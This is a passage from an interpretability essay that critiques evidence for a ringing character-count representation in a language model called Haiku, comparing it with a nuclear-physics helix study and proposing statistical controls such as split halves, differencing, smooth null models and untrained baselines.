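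Random directions are a weak control because they contain little of the activation. In a stream of 3,000 dimensions, six random directions hold about 0.2 per cent of a vector's squared length on average. Six other high-variance directions would be a fairer comparison. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is better evidence, since general damage to the model should have harmed both.

Principal components can also overlap with unrelated features that share the same dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less of a problem here, because the count subspace is active on most tokens and so is less suitable for sharing.

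For a more precise test, they returned to the prompt in which "aluminum" does not fit on the line. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count, 42, and added the one for another count *c*. To keep the two tokens consistent, they set the count at the earlier token six characters lower. Varying *c* changed the model's prediction of a line break, even when they swapped only the six-dimensional part of the mean vectors.

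They obtained similar results for the number of characters remaining, which Haiku represents in two dimensions. Removing that plane mainly harmed newline prediction, and replacing its contents changed whether the model broke the line.

These experiments show that Haiku reads the count from the subspace, but not that it depends on the ripples or the ringing. Removing the subspace removes slow and fast waves together, including those that carry the rough position in the line. Replacing one count with another moves the activation to another point on the same curve, so the curve keeps its shape. Both experiments would probably give similar results for a six-dimensional code without sidelobes. Replacing the count might even work with an untruncated exponential code, because its first six components can hold up to 91 per cent of the variance.

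Testing whether the model needs the ripples would require changing the curve's shape while keeping the counts in order. Researchers could shrink the faster waves in each token's activation, rescale the activation to its original length, and measure the effect on line-breaking. If performance did not drop, the model would not need those waves at full strength. If it did drop, the altered code might have lost resolution, or the later layers might have been adapted to the original code. Briefly training the later layers on the altered code would help distinguish these explanations.

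### A reply to the worry about phantom oscillations

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) faced the same doubt in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, where they trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. In the first three principal components, the learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix. Kitouni and colleagues gave two reasons to believe the components were meaningful.

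The first is that the network retained most of its performance when they set all but a few leading components at a given layer to zero and passed the result through the remaining layers. This shows that the network can use those components. It doesn't rule out phantom oscillations, though, because the leading components of any smooth code hold most of its variance, and a network that uses the code will usually depend on them.

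The second reason is that the components had more structure than smoothness would produce. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, with slower waves accounting for more variance. The proton vectors also separated even numbers from odd ones. That split alternates at every step, which makes it the fastest possible wave, so smoothness would have ranked it last by variance. The split makes physical sense, because the standard formula for binding energy has a term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd.

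The components of Haiku's character count are close to Fourier waves, as we would expect from smoothness alone, and nobody has reported an additional pattern like the even–odd split. This doesn't mean the count code is an artefact, but we can't tell from the shape of its components whether it is anything more than smooth.

In the strongest part of the nuclear study, Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to a section of the curve and changed the helix's dimensions. Making it longer shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and making it wider sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. They linked these effects to two terms in the standard formula. They chose the section that looked most like a helix, so the result may not hold for the rest of the curve. But the test varied the shape of the curve, which the interventions in Haiku did not.

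### Controls for a convincing study

No single control separates a truncated code from every alternative. The following ones address different sources of error.

1. **Publish the similarities before and after centring.** The inner products and the lengths of the vectors should accompany the cosines. If a stripe keeps its distance from the diagonal over most of the range, or changes it only as fast as the band widens, the ends of the range are unlikely to be its cause.

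2. **Split the documents into two halves.** Researchers can compute mean vectors separately for each half and take cosines between the two sets. Sampling errors from one half are then unrelated to those from the other. Principal components from one half should also reveal the same curve in the other half.

3. **Compare values with differences.** Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, recommend this to economists who look for common factors in data that drift over time. For counts, it means subtracting each mean vector from the next and running PCA on the results. With 150 values, six components would hold only about 4 per cent of the variance of these differences for a random walk, and about the same for the exponential code above. For a code confined to six dimensions, they would hold all of it. Differences amplify noise, so this test needs precise averages. It also cannot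 distinguish a truncated narrow band from a broad, bell-shaped one, because both produce smooth curves in few dimensions.

4. **Use a null model that is smooth.** Shuffling the count labels destroys the similarity between neighbours, so a real code will look special by comparison whether or not it rings. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* makes a related point about brain recordings: ordinary shuffles preserve either the dimensionality of the data or its smoothness, but not both. Random smooth paths in six dimensions would preserve both. Distant points on such a path often have cosines of around 0.4 in either direction, but in irregular places. Regular stripes along the diagonal would therefore be more informative than a single row that rises and falls.

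5. **Avoid a null model that already contains the ringing.** *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* uses random surrogate data that preserve the covariances in the original recordings. This is a good way to test whether a finding follows from those covariances. But the similarities between counts are themselves covariances, so surrogates of this kind would ring whenever the original data did.

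6. **Run the same probes on simulated codes.** The simulations should include broad, non-negative similarity curves with as much noise as the model's activations. If their probes ring as strongly as the real ones, the probe results add nothing to the case for truncation.

7. **Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model.** With random weights and the same text, any stripes must come from the architecture, the text or the analysis.
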